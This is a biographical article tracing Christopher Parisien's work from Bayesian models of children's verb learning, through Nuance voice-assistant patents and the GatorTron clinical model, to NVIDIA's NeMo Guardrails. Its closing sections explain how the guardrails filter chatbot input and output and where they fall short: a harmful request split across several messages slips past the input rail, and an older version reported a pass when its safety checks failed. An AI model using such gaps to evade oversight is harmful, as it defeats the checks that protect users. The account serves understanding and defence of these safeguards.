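# Christopher Parisien: From Computational Linguistics to Language Model Safety at NVIDIA

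## Training in neuroscience and child language research, to 2011

Christopher Parisien is a computational linguist who built statistical models of how children learn verbs, worked on voice assistants at Nuance Communications, and then joined the chip and software company NVIDIA, where they turned to the safety of language models. Parisien's page in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of computational linguistics papers, lists nothing between 2011 and 2022, though patents from Nuance partly fill the gap. The page then lists a series of papers on controlling chatbots, including the 2023 paper on NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit whose runtime is inspired by dialogue management. Parisien's career matters to the safety of large language models mainly because at least one of the field's working tools grew out of the older practice of designing automated conversations, and Parisien has worked on both.

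A dialogue system is software that converses with a user in speech or text, often to complete a task such as a booking. Its natural language understanding (NLU) component turns the user's words into a structured meaning, and its dialogue manager decides what happens next in the conversation. An intent is a label from a fixed list for what the user wants, such as "book a flight". In later work, Parisien tried to do without the list by using canonical forms, which are short phrases that a model generates. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate language. A guardrail, or rail, is a mechanism that constrains what an LLM application accepts, says or does.

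### Neurons and a robot car at Waterloo

Parisien's first research was on models of neural inhibition. Parisien did this work at the Centre for Theoretical Neuroscience at the University of Waterloo, in Ontario, according to Parisien's student web page at the University of Toronto. A conference poster with Chris Eliasmith and Charles Anderson followed in 2006, and a full paper in *Neural Computation* in 2008, after Parisien had moved to Toronto.

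With rare exceptions, a neuron in the cortex either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits all of them, a regularity that neuroscientists call Dale's Principle. Modellers who calculate or train the connections in a network usually ignore it, and end up with single neurons that do both. Adding an inhibitory neuron for each negative connection would fix this, but as many as half the cells in some models would then be inhibitory, compared with about a fifth in the cortex. *Solving the problem of negative synaptic weights in cortical models*, by Parisien, Anderson and Eliasmith, gives a general two-step method for converting these networks. If a neuron has incoming weights of −0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, the first step adds 0.3 to each, giving 0, 0.4 and 0.8. This removes the negative weight, but the neuron now receives too much current. In the second step, a small population of inhibitory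 neurons, fed by the same source, estimates the surplus and subtracts it. The converted network has about 20 per cent more cells than the original. In simulations, the method closely reproduced both a network that passes a signal along and a recurrent one that holds a value over time. A later forum question, *Nengo implementation of Parisien transform*, shows that users of the neural simulation package Nengo know the method by Parisien's name.

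Parisien wrote the other Waterloo paper, *Robosemantics*, with the philosopher Paul Thagard. Published in *Minds and Machines* in 2008, it is about Stanley, the driverless Volkswagen that won a 2005 desert race run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Parisien and Thagard examined the car's hardware and software to work out how it represents the road. They argued that the car refutes one family of objections to strong artificial intelligence, those which hold that a computer's internal symbols cannot really be about anything.

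### Sorting words into categories

For a master's degree at Toronto, Parisien studied how children learn categories of words, such as nouns, from running speech without labels. By the age of two, children already show some grasp of which words behave as nouns. *An Incremental Bayesian Model for Learning Syntactic Categories* (Parisien, Fazly and Stevenson, 2008) describes a program that learns similar categories from raw transcripts. Earlier programs had mostly gathered statistics over a whole body of text before sorting any words, but this one takes utterances in order and sorts each word as it arrives. It adapts a general theory of human categorization that the psychologist John Anderson published in 1991. Suzanne Stevenson, one of the paper's co-authors, later became Parisien's doctoral advisor.

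The unit that the model sorts is a single use of a word together with its surroundings: the word itself, the two words before it and the two after. Parisien and colleagues call this a frame. In "I gave Josie a present", the frame for "Josie" holds "I", "gave", "a" and "present" as context. For every frame the model computes a score for each existing category and one for a new, empty category, then picks the highest. The score is the product of two numbers. One is a prior, which depends only on size. If the model has so far seen n frames, and category k holds n_k of them, then

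P(k) = c·n_k / ((1 − c) + c·n) for an existing category, and

P(new) = (1 − c) / ((1 − c) + c·n) for a new one,

with c set at 0.95. The other number is the fit: how probable this word, in these surroundings, would be in that category.

Suppose, for example, that the model has processed 200 frames, with 100 in one category, mostly verbs, and 20 in another, mostly names. The priors are then about 0.50 for the verbs, 0.10 for the names and 0.0003 for a new category. If the next frame, for "Josie", is ten times as probable among the names as among the verbs, the model puts it with the names, because 0.10 × 10 is more than 0.50 × 1. It would open a new category only if the frame were more than 380 times as probable there as among the names. After a single frame, the prior for a new category is 0.05, so the model opens new categories much more easily at the start.

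Half of the fit estimate for each context word, such as "gave", depends on whether that word has appeared in the same position in this category before. The other half depends on whether words the model has already grouped with "gave" have appeared there. A frame can therefore join a category with which it shares no context words. Linguists call this use of earlier learning to support later learning "bootstrapping".

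The model also limits how quickly it generalizes. A new category can contain uses of only one word, so "dog" and "cat" start in separate categories. After every 100 frames, the model looks for pairs of categories that have similar contexts and at least ten frames each, and it merges a pair only if doing so makes the last 100 frames more probable. Both categories in the example above would already be the result of a merger. Parisien and colleagues based this approach on evidence that children first form cautious hypotheses about single words and generalize later.

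They used the Manchester corpus, which contains transcripts of mothers talking to 12 British children between 20 months and three years old. They trained on about 672,000 words and tested on 11,000. By a conservative estimate, a child hears 1.5 million words a year, more than twice the amount used for training.

In the first experiment they compared the model's categories with ordinary parts of speech. A version that used only the context words did well early but levelled off at around 200,000 words. A version that used only its own categories started slowly, because it had none to begin with, but later overtook the first. Combining the two worked better than either alone. The absolute scores were modest, none much above 0.2 on a strict index where random grouping scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. The combined model ended with 411 categories in use, far more than a grammar book lists,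 but 92.5 per cent of the test words fell into the 25 largest.

Next they gave the model invented words in typical noun, verb and adjective positions. It categorised the nouns better than the verbs until late in training and hardly learned adjectives at all, which is roughly the order in which children acquire them. Parisien and colleagues note that this order may only reflect frequency, since 35.4 per cent of the words in the corpus are nouns, 24.3 per cent verbs and 2.9 per cent adjectives. A third experiment used ambiguous words such as "kiss". When a word was new, or about equally common as a noun and a verb, the model used the context to choose the right kind of category. When the word had appeared mostly as one or the other, context could not override that bias, although it had more influence as the bias weakened. Adults show a similar pattern.

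### From single verbs to classes of verbs

Parisien's doctoral work with Stevenson moved from parts of speech to verbs. *Modelling the acquisition of verb polysemy in children* (Parisien and Stevenson, 2009) sorted uses of "get" by sense, using the 2008 prior in different notation. The only change to the prior was a setting that made new groups about nineteen times as likely, relative to old ones. Parisien and Stevenson also replaced the one-pass procedure with one that revisits its decisions thousands of times and averages over the results.

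Given only simple grammatical features, such as whether the verb has an object or a second object and which preposition it takes, the model separated the most common senses of "get" fairly well. "Become" ("Jim got fired") scored 59 out of 100 and "obtain" ("I got a book") scored 57. The sense in "I got you a book" scored only 33, whereas children often produce that sense early, even though it makes up only 2 or 3 per cent of what they hear. Parisien and Stevenson concluded that grammatical features alone cannot explain the order in which children learn the senses.

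The larger question was how people know how to use a verb they have never heard before. On the same student page, Parisien makes one up, complaining that he needs an hour and a half to "glummox a paper to my advisor". A reader can tell that glummoxing involves sending something, because the verb's arguments are arranged as they would be for "send" or "mail". The reader would probably also accept "glummox my advisor a paper". Some English verbs allow both patterns, as in "give the toy to her" and "give her the toy", which linguists call the dative alternation. Children seem to use it with invented verbs by the age of three.

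Researchers had long been debating whether such children have abstract grammar. On the usage-based view, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello defends, young children store patterns verb by verb and abstract from them slowly. Others, such as Cynthia Fisher, argue that children have general patterns from early on. Parisien and Stevenson (2010), in *Learning verb alternations in a usage-based Bayesian model*, tried to connect the two positions by showing how the abstractions could grow out of the stored uses. They compared two models. Model 1 groups individual uses into constructions, such as the "to" form and the double-object form, and records how often each verb occurs in each construction. Model 2 adds a level that groups verbs with similar profiles of use into classes, and a verb's class then influences the model's predictions for that verb. Neither model has a preset number of constructions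 or classes.

Some more invented figures show why the extra level matters. Suppose a new verb appears twice, both times in the "to" form, and prior expectations count as much as two further observations. In Model 1, those expectations come from all verbs pooled. If the double-object form makes up 1 per cent of all uses, its estimated probability for the new verb is (0 + 2 × 0.01) / 4, or 0.5 per cent, and any unrelated construction with the same overall frequency gets the same estimate. In Model 2, if the new verb is grouped with "give" and "show" in a class where the double-object form makes up 40 per cent of uses, the estimate is (0 + 2 × 0.4) / 4, or 20 per cent.

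Parisien and Stevenson ran both models on the Manchester corpus, one child's data at a time, with between 4,400 and 10,700 verb uses per child. The automatic parser had misparsed many double-object sentences, so they corrected a sample of the dative verbs by hand and used it to correct the test data. For verbs already in the data, the two models behaved alike, so the classes added nothing. With an invented verb, Model 1 gave a high probability only to the forms it had just seen. Model 2, after two examples of the "to" form, rated the unseen double-object form much more likely than an unrelated construction of similar frequency. After double-object examples, it rated the unseen "to" form only slightly more likely than such a construction.

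Three-year-olds have the opposite bias, towards the "to" form. Parisien and Stevenson attributed the difference to the small size of the corpus, because frequent dative verbs favour the double-object form and a small sample misses many of the rarer verbs that do not.

A reading group at the University of California, Irvine, responded in a blog post, *Thoughts on Parisien & Stevenson (2010)* (2010). The group welcomed a model that learns constructions and classes together, but doubted that the gap between the two models was a large advantage. It also objected that the corpus is supposed to represent what children hear, so a model of what is learnable from that speech ought to generalize as children do. The doubt about size is fair for the weaker direction, where Parisien and Stevenson themselves call the effect slight. The objection about the corpus is harder to settle. No single run had more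 than 10,700 verb uses to learn from, far fewer than a child hears, so the small-sample explanation is plausible to a degree. But as the group pointed out, that explanation is harder to accept if the data from a dozen families are all skewed in the same wrong direction.

A follow-up paper, *Generalizing between form and meaning using learned verb classes* (Parisien and Stevenson, 2011), made a better case for verb classes. It added rough information about meaning, such as whether the subject is animate and whether the event involves motion or a change of state. Parisien and Stevenson trained the model on 170,076 verb uses from speech to one British boy between two and five. They then presented an invented verb in 24 sentences without any meaning attached, and tested whether the model matched it better to an event like breaking or one like laughing. If the verb switched between "John broke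 the vase" and "the vase broke" patterns, the model strongly favoured breaking. It favoured laughing only when the verb never took an object and its subjects were always animate. When they removed the classes and compared the new verb directly with each of the 1,393 known verbs, the preference for breaking stayed at 96 to 98 per cent whatever the sentences looked like, because the noise in so many separate comparisons obscured the signal. This was the only alternative to classes they tested.

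The model also used a verb's meaning to predict its grammar. When an invented verb had appeared only without an object, the model rated its use with an object as more likely if the verb meant something like "roll" or "break" than if it meant something like "fall", "giggle" or "disappear". Adults and children make similar judgements. For three of the five kinds of meaning, the more often the verb had appeared without an object, the less likely the model rated its use with one. The human study on which the experiment was based had tested for this effect and found it with familiar verbs but not with invented ones.

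Parisien's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Bayesian Models of Verb Learning in Children* (2011), combined the studies of "get", alternations and meaning. By then the model was also being used outside child language research. Working with Martha Palmer's group at the University of Colorado, Bonial, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Incorporating Coercive Constructions into a Verb Lexicon*, used it to estimate which verbs can be used in unusual patterns, as in "She blinked the snow off her lashes". They found that at least some verbs in 206 classes of VerbNet, a widely used verb dictionary for software, allow this pattern, while VerbNet recorded it for 58 classes. The National Science Foundation (2011) gave the university $300,000 to continue this line of work until 2015, in a project described as based on Parisien and Stevenson's model.

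## Voice assistants at Nuance and clinical language at NVIDIA, 2012 to 2021

The next public record of Parisien's work after the 2011 thesis is a patent application that Nuance Communications, a speech technology company, filed on 1 October 2012. Nuance filed two more, on 12 November and 12 December. Parisien, Matthieu Hebert and Jean-Philippe Robichaud are inventors on all three, and the December application lists five other inventors. The US patent office granted the patents between 2015 and 2019.

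These three patents suggest that Parisien was working with people at Nuance by the autumn of 2012, but patents don't record job titles or employment dates, so they don't show when Parisien arrived or left. All three applications were filed within eleven weeks, so the later grant dates are not evidence of a longer stay. The patent-ranking page *Christopher Parisien* lists all three under Microsoft, but that is not evidence that Parisien worked there. Microsoft acquired Nuance in 2022, according to *Vlad Sejnoha*, the Boston Investment Conference's profile of Nuance's former chief technology officer.

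### From a spoken request to an interpretation

The December application became the most detailed of the patents, *Multi-domain natural language processing architecture* (Hebert, Robichaud and colleagues, 2019). It describes an NLU system for requests to a smartphone, such as "search for schedule of miami heat". Its example of a product is Dragon Go!, an app that took spoken queries and fetched results from several websites at once.

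The system first looks for mentions, which are groups of words that express a single concept. It tags "search for" as an intention to search and "miami heat" as a sports team, and leaves "schedule of" untagged. It then adds semantic attachments, the patent's term for extra information that other software can use. The attachment for "miami heat" is the address of the team's web page. For "Christmas Eve" or "day before Christmas", it would be a calendar date.

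Several domain pipelines then work on the request in parallel, each covering a subject such as books, films or music. A pipeline runs only if it has a mention it can use. In the patent's sample code, the books pipeline needs a book or a writer, so the two tags above would not start it. Each pipeline that runs produces a ranked list of interpretations of the whole sentence.

To build that list, the pipeline looks for ways to cover the sentence with mentions and leftover words. Each mention adds 0.223 to an interpretation's score and each leftover word adds 0.693, and the interpretation with the lowest total comes first. For "get directions from memphis to boston mass", the best interpretation scores 0.669, with three mentions for the request for directions, the starting point and the destination "to boston mass". Treating "mass" as a separate mention of a state raises the score to 0.892, and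 leaving it as a stray word raises it to 1.362. The weights 0.223 and 0.693 are the negative logarithms of 0.8 and 0.5, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Hebert and colleagues call the weights a reasonable starting point that may not suit every use.

A classifier then works out the intent by comparing the mentions with a database of templates. In "play boston", for example, "boston" could mean the city or the band. "Play" with a location resembles only a map-search template and scores 0.085, while "play" with an artist matches a music template exactly and scores 1.

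Before the interpretations leave the pipeline, another component ranks them again using all the evidence so far, including how confident the system is in each mention and how well the template fits. In one version, each interpretation i gets a score s_i, the weighted sum of its evidence, and the system turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j),

where the sum runs over all the interpretations in the list. If there were two, with scores of 2.0 and 1.5, they would get about 62 and 38 per cent. The second would stay on the list. Ranking is easier than judging each interpretation in isolation, because the component only has to decide which of the available ones is better.

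Finally, a global ranker compares the lists from all the pipelines and chooses an interpretation. It can also use outside information, such as which films are in cinemas. The patent gives no competing interpretation of the Miami Heat request, but a films pipeline could conceivably interpret it as a search for showings of the 1995 film *Heat* in Miami. A list of current films would make that interpretation less likely if *Heat* were not on it. In the patent's own example, "buy harry potter", the books and films pipelines would both produce good interpretations, and the words alone do not show whether the user wants the book or the DVD.

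Nicolae Duta, one of Parisien's co-inventors on the December patent, describes a popular method of the time in *Natural Language Understanding and Prediction* (2014). One classifier picks the domain, or subject, a second picks the intent within that domain, and a third step extracts details such as the date. In this older method, a mistake in the first step rules out the right answer in the later ones. The Nuance design avoids this by keeping competing interpretations until the end, but it requires more computation and produces longer lists to rank.

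### Rules, statistics and the cost of a new domain

The great advantage of hand-written rules for Nuance was that they worked before the company had any data from users. They were also predictable, good at dates and addresses, and a convenient way to load long lists of businesses or celebrities. But rules tend to find too many possible mentions, and some versions of the system used hundreds of separate grammars, which took time to load. A statistical tagger uses context better and produces a shorter list that is easier to rank, but it needs labelled examples. Hebert and colleagues therefore proposed starting with rules and adding statistical models as data arrived. Even then, the rules could remain useful, because the statistical tagger could use their output as evidence.

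Each new domain still took a lot of human work. Developers had to list the kinds of mention it could use, write or adapt grammars to find them, and write the first templates by hand. Later, people had to label real requests. The patent does not quantify this work, but Duta, writing about such systems in general, describes grammar design as "tedious, slow" and dependent on expertise. People labelling the same data also disagree. The disagreement may be 6 per cent for plain transcription and can be much higher for meaning.

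The separate pipelines saved some work, because developers could add or remove a domain without rebuilding the others, and new data normally meant retraining only the model that finds mentions. But the template database could become unwieldy in complex domains, and sometimes the same template fitted two intents. People also had to write most of the categories in advance at Nuance, whereas the model in Parisien's doctoral work on verbs had determined the number of classes automatically.

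### Context and data on the phone

The systems in the other two patents also use information that is not in the words of a request. *Situation aware NLU/NLP* (Hebert, Robichaud and Parisien, 2017), from the application of 1 October 2012, describes a system that records the user's context and uses it to bias how requests are interpreted. According to the claims reproduced in RPX's *Situation aware NLU/NLP*, the bias applies to the same kind of parallel pipelines. Judging by the December patent, context might include the app in use, the state of the dialogue and the time of day.

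The November application describes splitting natural language understanding between a phone and a server. The European Patent Office's *DISTRIBUTED NLU/NLP* (2015) records that it became a US patent on 27 October 2015. Suppose a user says "call Anya" and the name is only in the phone's address book. The phone can match the name, but the server might discard the right interpretation because it lacks the name. According to the claims in RPX's *Distributed natural language understanding and processing using local data sources*, the server has "pseudo data" in place of the phone's data so that it doesn't discard such interpretations. The phone then ranks its own interpretations together with the server's.

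### The move to health care

Parisien's move from Nuance to NVIDIA is poorly documented. In an undated biography, *Christopher Parisien*, NVIDIA describes Parisien as an applied scientist working on conversational AI for health care. According to the biography, Parisien previously led teams of researchers and engineers and developed software for virtual assistants, for interpreting clinical language and for "patient-centered care". The biography does not name the earlier employers or give any dates, so it is unclear whether the clinical work began at Nuance or elsewhere. Parisien's start date at NVIDIA is also undocumented. The only title in the biography is "applied scientist", so it does not support the more senior title "senior applied research manager".

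The biography page lists one article under Parisien's name, the NVIDIA tutorial *Building Transcription and Entity Recognition Apps Using NVIDIA Riva*. Riva is NVIDIA's software for building speech and language services, and NVIDIA's developer forum has the same article under the product's earlier name, Jarvis. A sample log in the tutorial is dated 28 January 2021, so Parisien had probably joined the company by that year.

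The tutorial starts from the problem that patients forget what the doctor told them in a video appointment about a new drug or its side effects. It explains how to build a video chat that transcribes the conversation and highlights the medical terms. The browser copies the sound from the microphone and sends it to a server, which passes it to Riva. Riva returns a provisional transcript that changes as the person speaks, and a final one at each short pause. Only the final transcript goes to the tagger, and the tagged text then appears on both people's screens.

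Tagging is the same task as the mention-finding in the Nuance patent, but the method had changed. Riva's standard tagger recognised people, places, organisations and times. To make a medical one, the tutorial further trains BERT, a language model already trained on general text, on doctors' notes in which people have marked problems, treatments and tests. In the phrase "coronary artery disease, status post coronary artery bypass graft", the first three words are a problem and the last four a treatment. A developer no longer had to write grammars for the new domain, but someone still had to label the notes.

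The tutorial gives no accuracy figures. Its training data are written notes, but the app has to tag transcribed speech, including any transcription errors, and the tutorial does not test how well the model does this. BERT was probably not the best available starting point. NVIDIA had reported in 2020, in *NVIDIA Research at C-MIMI*, that models trained on biomedical articles tagged clinical text better than general ones. That account does not mention Parisien.

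### GatorTron

Parisien's best-documented clinical work is on GatorTron, a language model that the University of Florida and NVIDIA built for medical records. *A large language model for electronic health records* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model and lists Parisien as the sixth of 19 authors. The author list does not show what Parisien contributed.

Doctors record much of what they know about a patient in ordinary prose, which is hard for conventional software to use. Before GatorTron, the largest model trained on such notes had 110 million parameters, the numbers a network learns during training. Yang and colleagues trained GatorTron in three sizes, with 345 million, 3.9 billion and 8.9 billion parameters. They used about 290 million notes on nearly 2.5 million patients, written at the university's hospitals and clinics between 2011 and 2021. After they replaced names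 and other identifying details with dummy text, the notes came to more than 82 billion words. Biomedical articles, Wikipedia and a smaller public set of clinical notes brought the total above 90 billion. The largest model took about six days to train on 992 of NVIDIA's A100 chips.

This first stage of training needed no human labels. The model learned to fill in the 15 per cent of the text that had been hidden, and to tell whether two consecutive passages were in the right order. The researchers then trained it separately for each of five tasks, on examples labelled by experts. To answer a question about a patient, GatorTron marks where the answer begins and ends in the record, rather than writing a reply as a chatbot does.

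The table compares it with the earlier models ClinicalBERT, which has 110 million parameters, and BioMegatron, which NVIDIA had trained mainly on biomedical articles. All scores are out of 100. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that it finds.

| Task and measure | ClinicalBERT | BioMegatron | GatorTron, 345 million | GatorTron, 8.9 billion |
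|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding problems, treatments and tests (F1, 2010 data) | 87.8 | 86.9 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| Linking drugs to side effects (F1) | 95.4 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 96.3 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are (correlation × 100) | 87.9 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 89.0 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows from a sentence (accuracy) | 82.7 | 83.9 | 86.7 | 90.2 |
| Answering questions about medication (exact match) | 24.1 | 28.8 | 29.8 | 31.6 |
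| Answering questions about relations, such as which tests bear on a diagnosis (exact match) | 85.3 | 87.9 | 90.3 | 93.1 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise gains of 9.6 per cent for judging conclusions and 9.5 per cent for answering questions, but these figures compare GatorTron with BioBERT, the weakest of the earlier models on both tests. Against BioMegatron, the gains are 6.3 points for judging conclusions and 5.2 for questions about relations. These are still substantial, and much larger than the gains on the simpler tasks, where the earlier models already did well.

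Both the clinical text and the larger size seem to have helped. The smallest GatorTron had less than a third as many parameters as the version of BioMegatron in the comparison, yet it did better on all but one of the paper's main measures. Going from 345 million to 8.9 billion parameters added 3.5 points on judging conclusions. More data helped some tasks more than others. When the researchers trained the smallest model on a quarter of the text, it lost 4.5 points on questions about relations but just 0.3 on judging conclusions.

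The largest model recognised long phrases better than ClinicalBERT did. In one note it found "a mildly dilated ascending aorta", where ClinicalBERT marked only "mildly dilated". But the largest model gave the exact answer to fewer than a third of the medication questions and had trouble finding key facts in long passages.

GatorTron remained useful after newer models overtook it on some tasks. In *Generative Large Language Models Are All-purpose Text Analytics Engines* (2023), GatorTronGPT-20B, a text-generating successor, did 2.8 per cent better at judging conclusions, but GatorTron kept the best result on one classification task. *Optimizing Clinical Temporal Relation Extraction With Large Language Models*, a later study of timing events in medical records, used the smallest and largest GatorTron models alongside Meta's LLaMA 3.1, released in 2024.

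## From dialogue design to NeMo Guardrails, 2022 to 2024

In the same year as the GatorTron paper, Parisien returned to the problem, familiar from the Nuance patents, of how much work it takes to prepare a dialogue system for a new subject. *Prompt Learning for Domain Adaptation in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Sreedhar and Parisien, 2022) proposed having an LLM describe what the user wants in a few words instead of choosing an intent from a fixed list. Makesh Narsimhan Sreedhar, then at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, did the work as an NVIDIA intern and was publishing from the company by the following year.

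### Describing an intent instead of choosing one

An ordinary intent classifier can return only the labels it was trained on. If those include "book_flight" but no label for buses, it will put a request for a bus ticket under an existing label. Sreedhar and Parisien rewrote each label as a short phrase, so that "transfer_money" became "transfer money to bank account", and trained an LLM to generate the phrases. A model that had learned "buy flight roundtrip tickets" could then produce "buy bus roundtrip tickets" without any training on buses.

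They called these phrases canonical forms, a term from semantic parsing, which converts sentences into logical expressions. Experts in that field write grammars to produce canonical forms. Sreedhar and Parisien wrote theirs by hand, without a grammar, and kept them short because long, descriptive labels make a model more likely to invent details.

They trained the model with a method called p-tuning. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change an LLM's answers, so p-tuning replaces hand-written instructions with a soft prompt, a series of vectors that take the place of words but need not correspond to any. A small network with 14 million parameters generated 100 of these vectors. Each training example consisted of the vectors, the user's request, the cue "intent:" and the correct canonical form. The LLM predicted the canonical form, and the training procedure used its errors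 to adjust the small network, leaving the LLM's own parameters unchanged. After training, a developer needed to store only the vectors.

Sreedhar and Parisien tested three sizes of the language model Megatron-GPT on two collections of requests to virtual assistants. The model could generate any phrase, and they scored each one by matching it to the closest entry on a list of valid canonical forms. A working assistant would need a similar list, because it has to connect each request to a service it can call.

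The largest model, with 5 billion parameters, identified 95 and 94 per cent of intents in the two collections on subjects covered in training, compared with 88 and 91 per cent for BERT. The more important test used subjects left out of training, either with no examples from the new subject (zero-shot) or after a second round of p-tuning on a few examples from it (few-shot). The table gives the largest model's accuracy in per cent.

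| Subject left out of training | No examples | 10 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus bookings | 78.7 | 94.2 | 97.5 |
| Hotel reservations | 46.7 | 93.9 | 97.0 |
| Internet-connected devices | 2.2 | 75 | 87 |
| Playing films, audiobooks and other media | 1.2 | 68 | 89 |

The training data included flights and restaurants, which are close to buses and hotels, but nothing similar to the other two subjects. Zero-shot generalization therefore worked only between similar subjects, and it was unreliable for hotels. The few-shot results are stronger evidence for the method, since writing ten or fifty examples is much less work than building a new domain at Nuance.

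The wording of the canonical forms also mattered. When Sreedhar and Parisien used "search tickets for flight one way" for flights, the largest model got only 21 per cent of the bus requests right, because it had learned to associate "ticket" with flying. Changing the phrase to "search for flights one way" raised the score to 78.7 per cent. P-tuning had removed the need to find the right wording for the prompt, but developers still had to find it for the labels. With the original wording, ten example bus requests also raised the smallest model's accuracy from 8 to 76 per cent.

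### One political question in NeMo Guardrails

*NeMo Guardrails* (2023) presented an open-source toolkit for controlling LLM applications, with canonical forms as a central part. Its five authors, all at NVIDIA, were Traian Rebedea, Razvan Dinu, Sreedhar, Parisien and Jonathan Cohen, whom Sreedhar and Parisien had thanked for discussions in 2022. The paper marks Rebedea and Dinu as equal contributors, but there is no record of how the team divided the work.

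Developers can train an LLM to refuse certain requests or avoid certain language. These embedded rails are part of the model, so someone building an application with it cannot easily change them. NeMo Guardrails adds programmable rails, which are rules that the application's developer writes and the toolkit applies while the application runs. The toolkit acts as a dialogue manager between the user and the LLM, so the same rules can work with different models.

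Developers write the rules in Colang, a language that mixes English with the style of the programming language Python. NVIDIA created it because flow charts and similar methods of planning a dialogue did not suit the open-ended conversations people have with LLMs, according to NVIDIA's *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax*. The following lines, adapted from an example in Mintlify's *Colang Modeling Language*, stop a chatbot from discussing politics:

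```
define user ask about politics
  "Who should I vote for?"
  "Is the president doing a good job?"

define bot inform cannot answer
  "I can't help with political questions."

define flow politics
  user ask about politics
  bot inform cannot answer
```

The first block gives a canonical form and two examples of what a user might type. The second gives the chatbot's reply, and the last is a flow, which specifies what should happen in the conversation.

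Suppose a user asks, "Which party has the better tax plan?" This question is not one of the stored examples, so the toolkit finds the examples closest in meaning, normally the top five. It puts them into a prompt with general instructions, a sample conversation and the current one, and instructs the LLM to generate the canonical form of the new message. The output should be "ask about politics".

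To choose the next step, the toolkit then finds a flow that matches "ask about politics" and reads off the next line, "inform cannot answer". If no flow matched, it would prompt the LLM to generate a step. For instance, in a travel application with a flow for booking bus tickets, the LLM could generate a similar one for flights, much as the 2022 model had extended its labels from flights to buses.

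Finally, the toolkit produces the chatbot's message. The developer has written one here, so the user sees that exact sentence. Otherwise, the LLM would write a reply guided by the instruction "inform cannot answer".

The rail works only if the LLM gets the canonical form right. If it classified the tax question as "ask general question", the politics flow would not start and the chatbot might well answer the question.

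### Moderation, fact-checking and hallucination rails

Flows control the subject and course of a conversation, but they are a clumsy way to catch every harmful request or false statement. To catch these, Rebedea and colleagues added "execution rails", which are pieces of Python code that a flow can call. In the built-in safety rails, the code sends an LLM a yes-or-no question.

There are two moderation rails. The input rail checks whether the user's message would lead a language model to break its moderation policies. If the message passes, the chatbot generates a response, and the output rail checks whether that response is legal, ethical and harmless. The user sees the response only if it passes.

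The fact-checking rail is for applications that look up documents before answering. It prompts the LLM to check whether the proposed answer follows from the retrieved text. In one sample flow, a chatbot answering questions about an employment report withdraws any answer that fails the check and tells the user it doesn't know.

When there is no document to check against, the hallucination rail sends the LLM the same question several times, at a setting that varies its answers, then has it check whether one answer agrees with the rest. This works similarly to an earlier method called SelfCheckGPT, because invented details tend to change from one attempt to the next. A false claim that the model repeats every time would pass. In the sample flow for this rail, the chatbot keeps its answer but adds a warning.

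### Results on 2023 models

Rebedea and colleagues tested the toolkit on models that are long out of date, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing the toolkit's parts. They tested the flows with 231 banking queries, three for each of 77 intents. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced the expected canonical form for 77 per cent of them, and Meta's much smaller Llama 2 13B did so for 76 per cent. With only one stored example for each intent, text-davinci-003's score fell to 50 per cent.

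OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored just 38 per cent, because it often expressed the right meaning in different words. When the researchers accepted phrases close enough in meaning, its score rose to 73 per cent. The freedom to generate new phrases had been the main attraction of canonical forms in 2022, but a toolkit that matches them to existing flows must allow for some variation in wording.

The evaluation of the moderation rails used 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts from datasets published by Anthropic. Refusals by the model itself counted as blocking.

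| Model | Moderation rails | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | None | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | Input only | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003 | Input and output | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | None | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Input and output | close to 99% | 2% |

The rails made a very large difference to text-davinci-003, which had weak embedded rails. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they blocked about six more harmful prompts, but also two helpful ones. The harmful prompts came from an existing collection and weren't written to get past these rails, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

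The fact-checking rail was right about 80 per cent of the time on a test set in which half the answers were correct and half were subtly wrong, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The hallucination test had 20 questions, all based on false premises, such as one about when an undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was founded. On its own, text-davinci-003 identified none of them as unanswerable, while the rail caught 70 per cent. With gpt-3.5-turbo, adding the rail raised the proportion handled correctly from 65 to 95 per cent. These results are encouraging, but 20 questions is very little data, and because all of them were unanswerable, the test could not measure how often the rail would cast doubt on a true answer.

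### Cost, limits and present state

Going through all three stages took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as an ordinary LLM call. The toolkit could not run the stages at the same time because each depends on the one before. The political question above is cheaper because the developer has supplied both the flow and the reply, so the LLM only has to find the canonical form. In NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*, a greeting with a prepared flow and reply takes one call and 0.48 seconds, while "What is the capital of France?", which has neither, takes three calls and 1.79 seconds. Developers can now also combine the three stages in a single call.

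Rebedea and colleagues advised developers to use programmable rails together with embedded rails and to avoid relying on the toolkit alone where possible, especially for safety. Their results support this advice, since the best protection came from adding the rails to the model that already refused most harmful prompts. They also hoped to supplement the yes-or-no prompts in some of the execution rails with specially trained models, which became the main subject of Parisien's later work.

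More recently, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) objected in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that NeMo Guardrails and similar frameworks typically check individual inputs and outputs but do not enforce limits over a long series of exchanges or actions. For example, each reply from an automated tutor might be acceptable while the lessons gradually become too advanced for the student. They add that many of the checks are themselves error-prone models, and that using several can slow an application.

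This is a fair criticism of the 2023 moderation rails. The input rail's prompt contained only the user's latest message, so someone could spread a harmful request over several messages that each looked innocent. The criticism applies less well to Colang flows, which can cover several turns and, for instance, require users to prove their identity before going further. But a flow covers only the sequences its developer thought of, and few developers could anticipate every way a long conversation, or an AI agent's long task, might go wrong. Ramnauth and colleagues propose a second model that watches the whole interaction and can intervene, though they acknowledge that this does not provide absolute guarantees either.

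NVIDIA still develops the toolkit, and the *Release Notes* list 0.24.1 as the current version. Some recent changes fixed safety checks that could fail unnoticed. Before version 0.24.0, the toolkit could count a content-safety model's reply as a pass even when it couldn't read the reply. Its checking service could also report a pass when the requested rails had been unable to run.

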